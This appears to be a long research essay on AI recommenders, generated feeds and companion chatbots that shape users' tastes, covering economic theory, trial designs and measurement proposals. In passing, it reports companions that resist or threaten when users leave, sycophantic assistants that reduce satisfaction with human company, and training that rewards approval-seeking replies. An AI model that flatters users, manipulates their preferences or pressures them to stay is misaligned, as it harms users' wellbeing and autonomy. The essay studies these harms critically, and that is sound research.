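Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept up heavier or more personal use had lower wellbeing at the second survey, even after adjusting for their wellbeing at the first. Time spent with others in person accounted for much of the association: heavier users spent less time with others, and people who did so had lower wellbeing. The associations are small. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through the link with time spent with others.

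The study is observational, so people may have turned to chatbots because they felt worse or saw less of other people, rather than the reverse. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who moved to a new town in the spring might see less of her friends, feel worse and start talking to a chatbot in the evenings. Adjusting for how she felt a year earlier wouldn't rule out that explanation. The study is a good reason to run a longer experiment, but it can't show whether a chatbot changed a user's tastes.

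### A trial that would fill all four cells

Suppose a researcher wants to know how six months of the listener's music service affects people's tastes. She recruits people who have never used it and gives it to a random half of them. The others carry on as usual without it, and their tastes at the end serve as the baseline. The recruits should be strangers to one another because, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, users' choices can affect people around them who are in the control group.

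Before the trial starts, someone with no stake in the service picks a fixed set of outside goods, perhaps ten albums that the service neither makes nor selects. Everyone hears and rates them at the start and again after six months. Hearing an album twice may affect how much people like it, but it should do so in both groups.

At the end, both groups also listen to tracks that the service made. Because the service tailors its tracks, the researcher pairs each person in the control group with a user who gave similar ratings at the start, and plays both of them the tracks made for that user. She varies the order in which people hear albums and tracks. The final ratings then fill the table, here with invented figures:

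| | Without the service (baseline tastes) | With the service (induced tastes) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside albums | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| The service's tracks | 4.5 | 6.3 |

In this example, the service has lowered satisfaction with the albums by 0.8 points and raised satisfaction with its own tracks by 1.8. The interaction term is 6.3 − 4.5 − 5.2 + 6.0 = 2.6.

The trial wouldn't have to be very large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the researcher needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. If people drop out at the rate they did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the researcher would have to recruit about 280 per group. Detecting a half-point interaction takes about the same number of people if their ratings of albums and tracks have a correlation of 0.5.

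Several precautions would help separate tastes from other influences on the ratings. Nobody should see a predicted rating, and both groups should get the same information about who or what made each piece. Before hearing a piece, people could say how much they expect to like it, as on MovieLens, which would reveal differences in belief. The researcher should choose what people hear during the rating sessions, so that their habits don't affect the selection. Afterwards, she could give them an hour to choose freely from both albums and tracks. Their choices would be evidence of what they want, while the ratings would be evidence of what they like.

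A trial of an assistant could follow the same plan. Each participant would use a warm model, a cool one or none for six months, then talk to both models about a set topic. Steering makes this easier because researchers can restore exactly the same version at the end. A ten-minute conversation with a friendly human stranger could serve as the outside good. If people who had used the warm model enjoyed that conversation less than the control group did, that would be more direct evidence of harm than anything in the Character.AI survey.

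The researcher should then withdraw the system and repeat all the ratings about three months later, while the control group continues without it. People's feelings about losing the system may affect their ratings on the last day of use, as the jump in separation distress suggests. If the albums are back at 6.0 three months later, the service changed people's enjoyment of them only temporarily. The follow-up would also show whether people still want the service back when they no longer enjoy its tracks much.

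## Why does the comparison fail when one system supplies both goods and tastes?

Without the ten outside albums, the service could do well in a trial of that kind simply by teaching people to like its own tracks, whether or not this benefited them. Economists argued about a version of this problem decades before recommender systems existed.

### Galbraith's squirrel and Hayek's novels

People usually defend higher production by saying that it satisfies wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) answered that this defence fails if production also creates the wants. He thought production creates wants because people come to want what their neighbours buy and because firms advertise to create demand for what they make. He compared people who praise production for satisfying such wants to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel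 that the squirrel is turning.

His formal conclusion is milder than the squirrel suggests. He claimed only that economists can no longer assume more production makes people better off, not that it fails to. Suppose a man's car gives him 6 points of satisfaction until his neighbour buys a newer one, which lowers his satisfaction to 4. He buys the newer model too and is back at 6. By his present tastes the purchase was worth 2 points, but he is no more satisfied than he was before his neighbour's purchase.

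Galbraith also argued that wants created by advertising can't be very urgent, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This is less convincing, because doctors have to tell many people that they need treatment for high blood pressure, and that doesn't make the need any less urgent.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that society creates most wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. He thought people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody would long for novels if nobody wrote them, and Hayek's taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. If wants were unimportant because they came from other people, literature would be worthless, and schools would be wrong to teach children to enjoy poetry.

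Hayek showed that where a want comes from doesn't determine its value, and Galbraith showed that satisfying a want isn't enough to show a benefit if the process that satisfies it also created it. Both can be right, because some new wants make people enjoy what they already have less and others don't. The neighbour's car made the man less satisfied with his own. A child who learns to love novels usually likes her dinner and her friends as much as before, so her new tastes could pass even the strong form of the same-goods test.

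The two men disagreed more sharply about how much control a producer has. Hayek complained that Galbraith implied, without quite claiming, that producers determine what people want. Hayek thought every producer tries to do this, but each is only one influence among many. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He added that even if each consumer were under pressure from only one producer, the example of other people would soon outweigh that pressure.

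Hayek offered no data for this, though it was a sensible guess about a soap company advertising on a billboard. A system that talks to one person for an hour a day may have more influence, and it doesn't need complete control to cause trouble. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become highly effective at satisfying wants that it helped to induce, intensify or narrow. Ruan makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. But if it did happen, a same-goods test would go wrong in at least five ways.

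### Matching goods to tastes and tastes to goods

Suppose two listeners start with the same tastes and would rate any machine-made track 5. One joins a service that generates slow piano music, and the other joins a service that generates dance music. After a year, each loves what her own service plays and has lost patience with the other kind:

| | Original tastes | After the piano service | After the dance service |
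|---|---|---|---|
| Piano tracks | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Dance tracks | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Each firm can run a same-goods test on its own tracks and accurately report that its customer's new tastes score 4 points higher than her old ones and 7 points higher than those of the other firm's customer. But the two firms can't both have given their customer the better tastes. On an even mixture of piano and dance tracks, each customer averages 5.5, only half a point more than she started with.

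If a tester compares the two customers, the interaction term is 9 − 2 − 2 + 9 = 14. The whole difference comes from the match between goods and tastes, so the result depends on whose tracks the tester plays. Carroll and colleagues simulated a long-horizon recommender that had the same problem in a less tidy form. Its items were worth 7.49 by the tastes it had induced and −0.08 by its users' initial tastes.

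The music pupil also had a large interaction term, but nobody rewrote the quartets to suit what her teacher had taught her. A joint supplier can adjust both the goods and the tastes until they match, and there may be hundreds of possible matches. A high score on the supplier's own goods shows that it found one of them, but not that this match is a good one for the customer.

A platform can influence both goods and tastes without making any goods itself. *Performative Power* (2022) gives the example of video platforms such as YouTube and Twitch. The platform predicts how much revenue each channel will bring in from each viewer. If it changes its prediction method, channel owners may change their videos. If it changes its recommendations, viewers may change how long they watch each channel. The paper proposes measuring a platform's power by how much it could change either group's behavior.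 A platform with a lot of power over both groups is close to being a joint supplier, even though other people make the videos.

### Cheaper goods for a customer who is easier to please

A change of tastes can be a real improvement and still leave a person worse off, because of what the supplier does next. Suppose someone's new tastes add 1 point to her satisfaction with every good, so that they pass the strong form of the test. Her supplier then replaces a good that was worth 6 by her old tastes with a cheaper one:

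| | Old tastes | New tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Original good | 6 | 7 |
| Cheaper replacement | 4 | 5 |

Her satisfaction falls from 6 to 5. The new tastes pass the test with either good, so repeating it after the replacement wouldn't reveal the loss. Looking only for a suspiciously close match between goods and tastes wouldn't reveal it either, because the interaction term is 5 − 4 − 7 + 6 = 0. A same-tastes test does reveal it, since the replacement is 2 points worse by both sets of tastes.

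Whether the supplier could have introduced the cheaper good without changing the customer's tastes depends on how she decides whether to stay. If she compares the service with a rival, her new tastes add a point to the rival's goods as well, so the supplier has no more room to cut quality than it had before. But if she cancels only when her evenings fall below a 5, her new tastes keep her with a service she would otherwise have cancelled over the cheaper good.

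The music pupil doesn't face this risk. When she comes to enjoy music more, nobody replaces her favourite recordings with worse ones, because the people who made them don't know about her and mostly wouldn't gain from it. The same-goods test works well for her because the goods stay the same.

### Charging more for a good she has come to love

A supplier can also raise a good's price without changing the good. Suppose a good was worth 6 to a buyer and cost her 3. Her tastes then change so that the same good is worth 9 to her, and the supplier raises the price to 7, so her surplus falls from 3 to 2.

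Holding the price fixed along with the good doesn't reveal the loss. The change in tastes would raise her surplus from 3 to 6 at the old price of 3, and from −1 to 2 at the new price of 7. The new tastes pass the test by 3 points at either price, even though her surplus fell from 3 to 2 when both the price and her tastes changed.

The supplier can't do this to a buyer who has good alternatives. She will stay only if she gets at least as much surplus as she could get elsewhere, so the supplier's limit is:

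Highest price = value of the good − surplus available elsewhere

If a rival offered her a surplus of 3, the original price of 3 would be at this limit, because 6 − 3 = 3. If the rival still offered her 3 after her tastes changed, the supplier could charge at most 9 − 3 = 6. It would then keep the entire benefit of her new tastes, and she would be as well off as before. The supplier could charge 7 and keep her only if the surplus she could get elsewhere fell to 2.

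So the buyer can end up with less than she started with only if her alternatives have got worse or she now likes them less. The rival may have closed or raised its price. Or the influence that made her love this good may also have put her off the rival's, and a test would detect this harm if it included the rival's good but not if it covered the supplier's good alone.

Dixit and Norman also objected to advertising because of its effect on prices. On what Bagwell calls the persuasive view, advertising makes customers loyal to a brand, so the firm loses fewer of them when it charges more. Their loyalty can also help keep new firms out. Edward Chamberlin, whose 1933 theory Bagwell summarises, saw that advertising could also lower prices, because a firm that sells more may produce each unit more cheaply, and customers who learn about prices from advertisements may switch more quickly. A change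 of tastes therefore doesn't always raise prices, though one that makes customers love one supplier's goods and dislike everyone else's probably does.

Many recommenders and assistants charge no money, but their users can still give up time and attention. If the listener now sits through eight minutes of adverts an hour instead of four, that is like doubling the price of her music.

### When there is nothing outside to compare

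The comparison fails most completely when the old goods disappear. If albums no longer exist, nobody can find out how much the listener would enjoy them now, so the row for albums has only its first figure, from when she still had them. The only goods left are those the supplier made after it began to influence her, and a same-goods test on those favours the supplier for the same reasons that applied to the piano and dance services.

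Goods can remain available but stop being independent of the service. If musicians start writing for the service's algorithm, as the creators in *Performative Power* may do, next year's albums will partly reflect what the service rewards. Older recordings are safer to use as outside goods, because a tester who picked ten of the new albums would be using music that the service had influenced, even though it had neither made nor selected them.

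Alternatively, the old goods may remain while the person loses the ability to enjoy them. Someone might rate an evening with a companion chatbot 7 and an evening with her friends 6, so she would lose 1 point an evening by giving up the chatbot. A year later she rates the chatbot 6 and her friends 3, so she would lose 3. She enjoys both less than she did, but she has a stronger reason to stay with the chatbot, and her log would probably show more visits than ever.

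The strong form of the test would detect this, provided the tester includes evenings with friends, but it might not a year later if the friends have stopped calling by then. Galbraith describes a man who raises money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking people down with his car to keep the beds full. The patients do need the beds, but what matters is how they came to need them and how much choice they have about leaving.

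A large loss from leaving isn't always a bad sign. People who love their work or their spouse would lose a lot by leaving because what they have is good, whereas the chatbot user's loss grew because everything else got worse for her. A tester can tell these cases apart only by tracking the two scores separately, since the difference between the scores is the same in both cases.

### When the system affects the answers

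A system that talks to people or shows them predictions may also influence how satisfied they say they are. That would make all of these problems harder to handle, because a tester couldn't rely on those reports to measure satisfaction.

Suppose someone's real satisfaction with the service's tracks has fallen from 6 to 5, and so has her satisfaction with outside albums. Her assistant often tells her how much her taste has matured, and she now rates everything 2 points higher than she would have otherwise:

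| | Before | Now, real satisfaction | Now, reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside albums | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| The service's tracks | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Her new tastes give her less satisfaction with both, but they pass the strong form of the test if we go by her reports. Testing with outside goods doesn't fix this, because the system raises her ratings of those goods too. The reported interaction term is still correct, at zero, because the 2 extra points cancel out. If the system raised only her ratings of its own tracks, the term would be 2, and a tester would see a match between goods and tastes that doesn't exist.

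Adomavicius and colleagues documented part of this when they showed that predicted ratings pull people's own ratings towards them. An assistant's conversation could have the same effect over months, including on ratings of things unrelated to the conversation, but this is an inference.

The problem is probably worse for assistants than for recommenders. Franklin and colleagues report that industry has largely abandoned recommenders that use people's stated ratings, because they predict behaviour less well. So a distorted rating may mislead a researcher without much affecting the recommenders now in common use. An assistant's training, by contrast, will tend to favour any way of replying that wins approval more readily without satisfying people better, even if nobody at the company intends it.

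### Why von Weizsäcker's theorems don't help

Von Weizsäcker avoids comparing satisfaction across tastes, so his approach might seem to escape these difficulties. It doesn't, because his theorems assume that a person's tastes depend only on what she herself has consumed. He says so in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, and his 2005 model gives the rule as an equation. With θ for tastes and x for goods:

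Rate of change of θ = Qx − αθ

The first term is the influence of what the person is consuming now, and the second makes earlier influences fade. If she keeps consuming the same goods, her tastes settle at Qx/α. Each steady pattern of consumption therefore leads to one set of tastes, which allows a single ranking V of goods to stand in for all her changing preferences.

Now suppose a system can also influence her directly, through how it describes things or what it praises, and call this influence u. The rule becomes:

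Rate of change of θ = Qx + u − αθ

Her tastes now settle at (Qx + u)/α. If Q is 1, α is 0.5 and she consumes 2 units (x = 2), they settle at 4 when the system leaves her alone (u = 0), at 6 when u is 1 and at 2 when u is −1. Because the same goods can go with many different tastes, and whoever controls u decides which, a ranking of goods alone cannot describe what she will come to prefer.

A supplier with this power could bring the listener back to her starting point through switches she welcomes. With her original figures, this can happen if the service can change her tastes without changing what she plays. While she is playing albums, it gives her the new tastes. She now prefers tracks by 7 to 3 and gladly switches. While she is playing tracks, it restores her old tastes, so she prefers albums by 6 to 4 and gladly switches back. She has approved of both moves, and she is playing albums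 again with her original tastes.

The service could charge her for each switch. If a point of satisfaction is worth a pound to her, she would pay up to £4 for the first switch and up to £2 for the second, so the service could take at most £6 from her each time round. This is the same number as her interaction term, because both are the sum of how much she prefers tracks by her new tastes and how much she prefers albums by her old ones.

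Her tastes meet von Weizsäcker's condition, although a real person would presumably notice the circle after going around once or twice. The circle is possible only because something other than consumption changed her tastes.

Von Weizsäcker thinks that imitation works much like adaptation to one's own consumption, so his approach can cover someone who copies her neighbours. For other influences he relies on competition. In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017), he suggests that the results of people's influence on each other's preferences are legitimate only if the influencers compete, and he believes they mostly do, at least for adults. This is a reasonable condition for a society, but a tester can't use it to determine whether a particular user is better off, and a joint supplier without serious rivals wouldn't meet it anyway.

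### Feeds of generated content

The listener's music service is an extreme case of joint supply. Researchers have documented parts of it, including commercial song generators and recommenders that respond to a listener's plays within the hour. But none of this work shows that a feed that generates its own content has changed anyone's lasting tastes, or that a firm has set out to build a feed that does so.

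The worry is partly about incentives. Franklin and colleagues point out that firms design commercial recommenders to serve their own interests, by getting people to click, buy or stay longer. But an ordinary recommender can offer only what other people have made. If it moved a listener towards a very peculiar taste, it might have nothing to play her. A generator could make the missing tracks, so it could match goods to far more tastes.

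But the same flexibility could make generated feeds safer. A firm with a limited catalogue has a reason to nudge people towards whatever it has plenty of. A system that can make anything could give someone who loves forty-minute albums as many as she likes without changing her tastes. Whether it would do so depends largely on cost. If a coherent forty-minute album costs much more to generate than twenty short tracks, the firm saves money when people come to prefer short tracks. As generation gets cheaper and better, that particular reason to change people's tastes should weaken.

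Personal generation would also weaken Hayek's reassurance that other people's example would outweigh any one producer's influence. When people listen to the same records, they can tell one another that a band has gone downhill. If each listener has tracks that nobody else has heard, her friends can't say whether hers have got worse. Some protection would probably remain, because her friends can still play her an old album and people do share generated songs.

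Testers also face a practical difficulty. A record company's album from ten years ago is easy to find, but a track generated for one person on one evening may be gone the next day unless the firm kept a copy. Without that copy, nobody can check whether the firm has been replacing better tracks with cheaper ones.

### Companion assistants

A companion assistant supplies conversation and, if people adapt to it, a taste for that kind of conversation. The evidence on companions is better than the evidence on generated feeds. In Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial, people enjoyed the warm models less as the month went on but were sadder to leave them. This fits the idea that the longer people use a companion, the worse off they are when they leave it. The trial doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't measure whether participants enjoyed time with other people less than before.

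Zhang and colleagues found a link between heavier chatbot use and less time with others, but either could cause the other. The claim that chatbot companions make human company less enjoyable is therefore a fairly bold inference.

The other dangers are more speculative. Once users had grown attached, a company could put a cheaper model behind the same name and voice, or charge more for the model they know. It would have the opportunity and a motive, and the two calculations above show how users could lose even if every change in their tastes had been an improvement. The trial can't show whether companies behave this way, because it kept each participant's model the same.

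AI companions seem especially likely to influence what their users report. A user who wonders whether her companion is good for her may well discuss the question with it. Even if its advice is honest, a researcher who later gives her a questionnaire will be collecting an opinion that she partly formed in conversation with the product.

### Parents, cuisines and religions

Supplying both goods and tastes isn't enough to condemn a supplier, because most of human culture seems to do both. Parents teach children what to like and also cook most of their meals. A religion may teach people to long for forgiveness and also offer it to them. This is Hayek's point about literature again. The firm that runs a feed may differ from these older suppliers in four ways that matter, some more than others.

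One explanation is the number of competing suppliers. Someone who grew up on her grandmother's cooking can eat at the restaurant next door, and no single cook can make the whole cuisine worse or more expensive. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because small children have hardly any alternative to their parents. Competition also protects people well against falling quality and rising prices without guaranteeing that they encounter competing tastes. The blog post *Manufacturing Preferences* mentions skin-lightening products in India, where decades of advertising have linked lighter skin with success. Every brand has an interest in that same message, however many brands there are.

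A feed also differs from a cuisine because it is targeted at each user. A cuisine is much the same for everyone who eats it, so when a popular dish gets worse, people notice together and complain. Targeting matters mainly because it makes a close match between goods and tastes easier to achieve and harder for anyone else to judge. It is not bad in itself. Parents know their own child far better than a recommender does, and a good music teacher chooses pieces to suit the pupil.

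Speed probably matters least. A cuisine develops over generations, so people have time to find out which habits make them ill. A feed can respond to a listener the same evening, although her tastes need not change as fast. But a single song can change what a teenager listens to for the rest of his life, and nobody thinks he needed protection from it. Fast changes are a worry when they are hard to reverse and nobody is checking the result.

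Who profits, and from what, matters more. Most parents pay for the food themselves and hope the child will one day manage without them, whereas a firm usually earns more if its customer never manages without it. But many people profit from tastes they helped create without harming anyone. A noodle shop profits from its regulars' love of its noodles, but they can still enjoy their own cooking at home.

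Some human joint suppliers treat people much worse than the noodle shop does. A sect might cut its members off from their families, teach them to fear everyone outside and ask for a growing share of their income. Most people would condemn it, even if its leaders were sincere and lived modestly. So losing the ability to leave harms people directly, whoever gains from it, and profit is mainly a clue to what a supplier is likely to do.

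By that standard, the listener's service is closer to the noodle shop for now, because it has rivals and she still owns her old records. It is worrying, though, that she found one of those records slow when her friend played it.

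## What can be tested when goods and tastes have one supplier?

A tester can start with the listener's old records, because the service neither made nor chose them. If the tester plays her only music of that kind, the service can't improve the result by matching its tracks more closely to the tastes it gave her.

### Trying the new tastes on outside goods

The outside-goods test is a same-goods test that leaves out everything the supplier makes or selects, so extra enjoyment of the supplier's own goods doesn't count. As in the six-month trial proposed earlier, someone independent chooses the goods in advance. The piano and dance services could each report a gain of 4 points on their own tracks, but each would fail the test on the other's tracks, whose scores fell from 5 to 2.

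The listener's score for albums fell from 6 to 3. Switching from the tracks to albums would have gained her 2 points by her old tastes, but would lose her 4 by her new ones. Half of this 6-point change comes from her liking the tracks more, which is a harmless reason to stay with the service. The other half comes from her liking albums less, which keeps her there by making the alternative less appealing.

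*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a real outside-goods test. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no assistant or talked every other day about personal matters with one that affirmed their views, stayed impartial or challenged them. People with the affirming assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the impartial one, a difference of about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They spent no less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. This feeling statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

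However, the quality of conversations with friends can also change. If an assistant told someone she was right about a quarrel, her later conversations with friends might have been worse even if her tastes hadn't changed. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one version of this explanation with another 1,099 people and found that a single affirming conversation didn't make them blame the other person more, though three weeks of affirmation might.

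Even a clear fall in satisfaction with outside goods is not always a harm. The man who trained his ear enjoyed ordinary recordings less afterwards but was arguably better off. Something similar may happen with people. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions. One man, whose former girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone else, said his companion had shown him a healthier way to behave. If he would now rate an evening with a controlling partner 3 instead of 6, the test would count the drop as a harm caused by the companion. Other participants had become less interested in human relationships in general, which looks much more like the harm the test is meant to detect.

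A tester can often tell these cases apart by including the best outside goods as well as the ordinary ones. For the man with the trained ear, the value of excellent recordings rose from 7 to 9, and his teacher didn't make them. If the young man would now get more from an evening with a kind partner, his best outside option has improved too. Such an improvement helps only if people can get the better goods, so high standards in partners are less useful to someone who never meets anyone who satisfies them.

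### Following people after they leave

A tester can also run the follow-up from the six-month trial on its own, by withdrawing the system and checking some months later whether people's enjoyment of other things has recovered and whether they want to return. By then the system is no longer there to influence their answers. The best way to test the wish to return is to offer them access.

Recovery is easier to interpret than a wish to return. Seven of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had broken up with an AI companion, and five of the seven went back. One woman couldn't manage more than a few days without hers and compared it to taking drugs. A man returned after about a year because he was lonely, and thought he would need his companions less with a busier social life. Another woman started using a companion after a human partner left her, and deleted the app about two months later, once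 she felt better.

Sixteen volunteers are too few to show how common each of these outcomes is, especially since the researchers found many of them through online communities for companion users. But the cases do show why a return is ambiguous. The woman who spoke of drugs may have returned because of a craving, while the lonely man may have returned because he had nothing better to do, which could be true even if his companion had never changed his tastes.

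Missing something isn't evidence that it was bad, either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which users of the companion app Replika said how much they would mourn various losses. They expected to mourn their companion more than anything else they were asked about, including other technologies, except a pet. Hardly anyone takes grief for a pet as evidence that the pet was bad for its owner. The music pupil might miss her teacher for years, and the teacher would then fail any test that counted the wish to return as a bad sign. A better reason for concern would be that the pupil no longer enjoyed music without the teacher.

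The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who neglects her friends for three years and enjoys their company again within three months of leaving has recovered fully but has still lost three years with them. A follow-up can only show whether the damage lasts, so the tester also needs measurements from the period of use.

How a system responds when a user leaves can affect the test result. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) discusses companions that resist when users try to leave, and recommends that designers make them accept the end of a relationship gracefully. It singles out companions that threaten suicide as needing safety measures. A user who has been through that might return out of guilt or stay away out of anger, and neither would reveal much about her tastes. A system can also upset users without trying to keep them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye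 to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, against 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. A tester should therefore give everyone the same neutral exit and wait a while before asking anything.

### Asking before the change

Everything so far happens after the service has changed someone's tastes. Suppose someone had told the listener before she subscribed that, within a year, most listeners like her come to prefer short tracks and find albums slow. She could then have said whether she wanted that change.

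This question is about what the listener wants her own preferences to be. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish he didn't want it. Getting her consent in advance prevents the service from defending itself with approval that it created, as it may have created her gladness about the tracks.

Consent is easiest to interpret when people approve of a change both before and after it. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) gives the example of Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad. The pictures are a nudge, a way of steering people's choices without taking any options away. Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed in *Nudge* that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves", and Ted's case clearly meets that standard.

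When a nudge changes a person's tastes, the standard can give different results depending on whether we use the earlier or later tastes. Gretchen likes the high-calorie lunches in her employer's cafeteria. When her employer moves the salad and fruit to the front, she starts choosing them and likes them a lot. The change has no obvious benefit by her earlier tastes but is a success by her later ones. The listener's case has the same structure. Mary's is harder, because she has no earlier preference to consult. She prefers whichever health plan she is automatically enrolled in, whether it is the cheap one or the expensive, comprehensive one.

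Sunstein replies that the standard still rules some things out, since the new cafeteria would fail it if Gretchen disliked the salad. But he concedes that choosing between Mary's two plans requires some direct inquiry into her welfare. He also suggests looking at what people choose when they are well informed and must choose actively. For music, that would mean asking people who know both albums and tracks and haven't already been influenced by any service. Such people may become hard to find.

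Sugden (2017), in a reply to Sunstein also titled *Better off, as judged by themselves*, thinks that even the later judgement is less settled than this. He takes up Sunstein's example of Thomas, whose doctor persuades him to have an operation by stressing its benefits. If Thomas then reads a website that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused, even as the staff prepare to wheel him into the theatre. His judgement may differ for each way of describing the operation.

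Advance consent has a serious problem if the service writes the question, because the wording can influence the answer. Many people will say yes to "Would you like music that grows with you?" Even careful researchers can influence answers. When Sunstein asked roughly 200 people whether they had any problem with self-control, 70% said they did. Sugden points out that the question began by saying that many people believe they have such a problem, which is itself a classic nudge.

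Sugden would rather count how many people use options that restrain them, such as the "panic buttons" that let online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. He cites a news report that customers of one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. A music service could offer a similar lock that reserved half of a listener's queue for albums for the next year. Her choosing it at the start would be better evidence of what she wanted her tastes to become than her answer to a friendly pop-up.

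A tester could also ask every question twice, describing the change once as a gain and once as a loss. The listener might agree to "come to love short tracks" but refuse to "lose patience with albums". If she gives different answers to two accurate descriptions of the same change, she hasn't really consented to it.

People can still refuse changes they would later endorse, and consent to changes that harm them. Jonathan, another of Sunstein's characters, used to like talking on the phone while driving. He stopped after seeing vivid warnings, and now can't imagine why anyone does it. If someone had asked him beforehand whether he wanted to lose the habit, he might well have said no. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled assistants, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the one that affirmed their views. Nobody had told them about possible harm to their relationships,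 so this wasn't informed consent, but it shows that a short trial is a poor substitute for information.

Asking people again after a break from the system would help with both problems. If they agreed before they started and still agree some months after stopping, they are in much the same position as Ted. Someone who says no at first can try a small dose and reconsider. *Constructive Alignment* includes a related requirement, reflective endorsement, under which a person mustn't end up rejecting what the system did. The requirement depends only on her final preferences, so a system could meet it by changing them. The paper therefore also limits how far a system may change them.

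### A budget for influence

The limit compares a person's tastes under the system with her baseline tastes. Let π be the way the system behaves and π0 a baseline way of behaving, such as doing as little as possible or, in education, doing what a human tutor would do. E[θt] is the average of the tastes she might have in month t, and d is a measure of the distance between two sets of tastes. The system's influence in month t is then:

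Δ(t) = d(E[θt] under π, E[θt] under π0)

*Constructive Alignment* permits the system's behaviour only if it meets two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δmax for every t

B is the most total influence allowed over the whole period, and δmax is the most allowed at any one time. Under these limits, a joint supplier can't move people's tastes far towards whatever is cheapest for it to provide before anyone knows whether those people will benefit.

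The limits don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. We can plot each person's two scores as a point and assume that both the music pupil and the listener would otherwise have kept their old tastes. The pupil goes from 6 for pop and 2 for quartets to 6 and 7, a distance of 5. The listener goes from 6 for albums and 4 for tracks to 3 and 7, a distance of √(9 + 9), or about 4.2. A cap of 4.5 would block the teacher's change and allow the music service's.

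The paper also allows a distance that adds up the sizes of the changes in each score. By this measure, the pupil has moved 5 points and the listener 6, so a cap of 5.5 would allow the teacher and stop the service. That result is better, but only by luck, because both distances treat a 3-point loss the same as a 3-point gain.

The formula for the monthly cap limits how far tastes can be from the baseline, although the paper presents the cap as a limit on how fast they change. With a cap of 2, a system could move someone from 2 points above her baseline to 2 points below it in a single month. The budget counts a change again in every month it lasts, so a 1-point change that lasts two years uses 24 points, while a 6-point craze that lasts three months uses 18. The budget can therefore restrict lasting education more than a short obsession.

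Comparing average tastes can also hide large changes in individual tastes. Suppose a firm tosses a coin to decide whether each new customer gets the piano service or the dance service. After a year, half of its customers rate piano 9 and dance 2, and the other half rate piano 2 and dance 9. The average rating is 5.5 for each activity, only 0.7 from the original 5 and 5, although every customer has moved a distance of 5. Comparing the full distribution of tastes would reveal this.

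The paper accepts that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements. It also admits that comparing a system against no intervention works badly when a person's existing tastes already reflect something harmful, such as addiction. An app that freed a smoker from his craving might reach its limit on taste change within a month. Such a limit is probably best used to decide which changes need a closer look. Small changes could go ahead, while large ones would need either good results with outside goods or the person's advance consent, which a pupil gives for the lessons she signs up for.

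### Health, skills and the standards of a role

A tester could also measure things that matter to people under almost any tastes, such as sleep, health, friendships and skills. Ruan proposes judging AI systems by whether they give people lasting capabilities to live well, and adds that once something important falls below a critical minimum, gains elsewhere can't make up for it. On that view, if someone's health collapsed, no amount of enjoyment from a feed would compensate.

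These measures are most useful when people's ratings depend on a system's charm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, warmth raised the ratings but not the health scores. Those scores came from questionnaires, so a persuasive companion could still influence them. Sleep records and tests of skill would be harder to distort.

These measures can also miss the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction with social life but no change in the time people spent with others, so a test that counted only hours would have found no effect. Similarly, the listener may sleep well and see her friends every week even though she has lost forty years' worth of albums.

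The measures are sometimes poor even when a person's life is going well. A young violinist who practises six hours a day may have a sore shoulder, too little sleep and few friends, and still be right to think this is the life for her. A sensible tester would treat the bad numbers as a reason to talk to her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that an assistant guided by people's behaviour may serve their short-term goals at the expense of their long-term wellbeing, but it leaves open how to balance the two.

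Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest judging an AI system by the standards that suit its role instead of by how well it matches its user's preferences. They think developers already do this to some extent. People who rate an assistant's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

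Their standard for a general-purpose assistant is what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending that one option is best. It respects the values behind her requests and doesn't help her harm other people. It lets her values change through exploration, reflection or deliberate effort, such as practising an art form to appreciate it better, but it doesn't manipulate them.

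A tester could apply this by asking independent judges to read a sample of conversations. The judges wouldn't have to estimate a user's baseline tastes or measure her old and new satisfaction on one scale. If an assistant told a user that her friends didn't understand her as well as it did, the judges could object without knowing whether she enjoyed hearing it.

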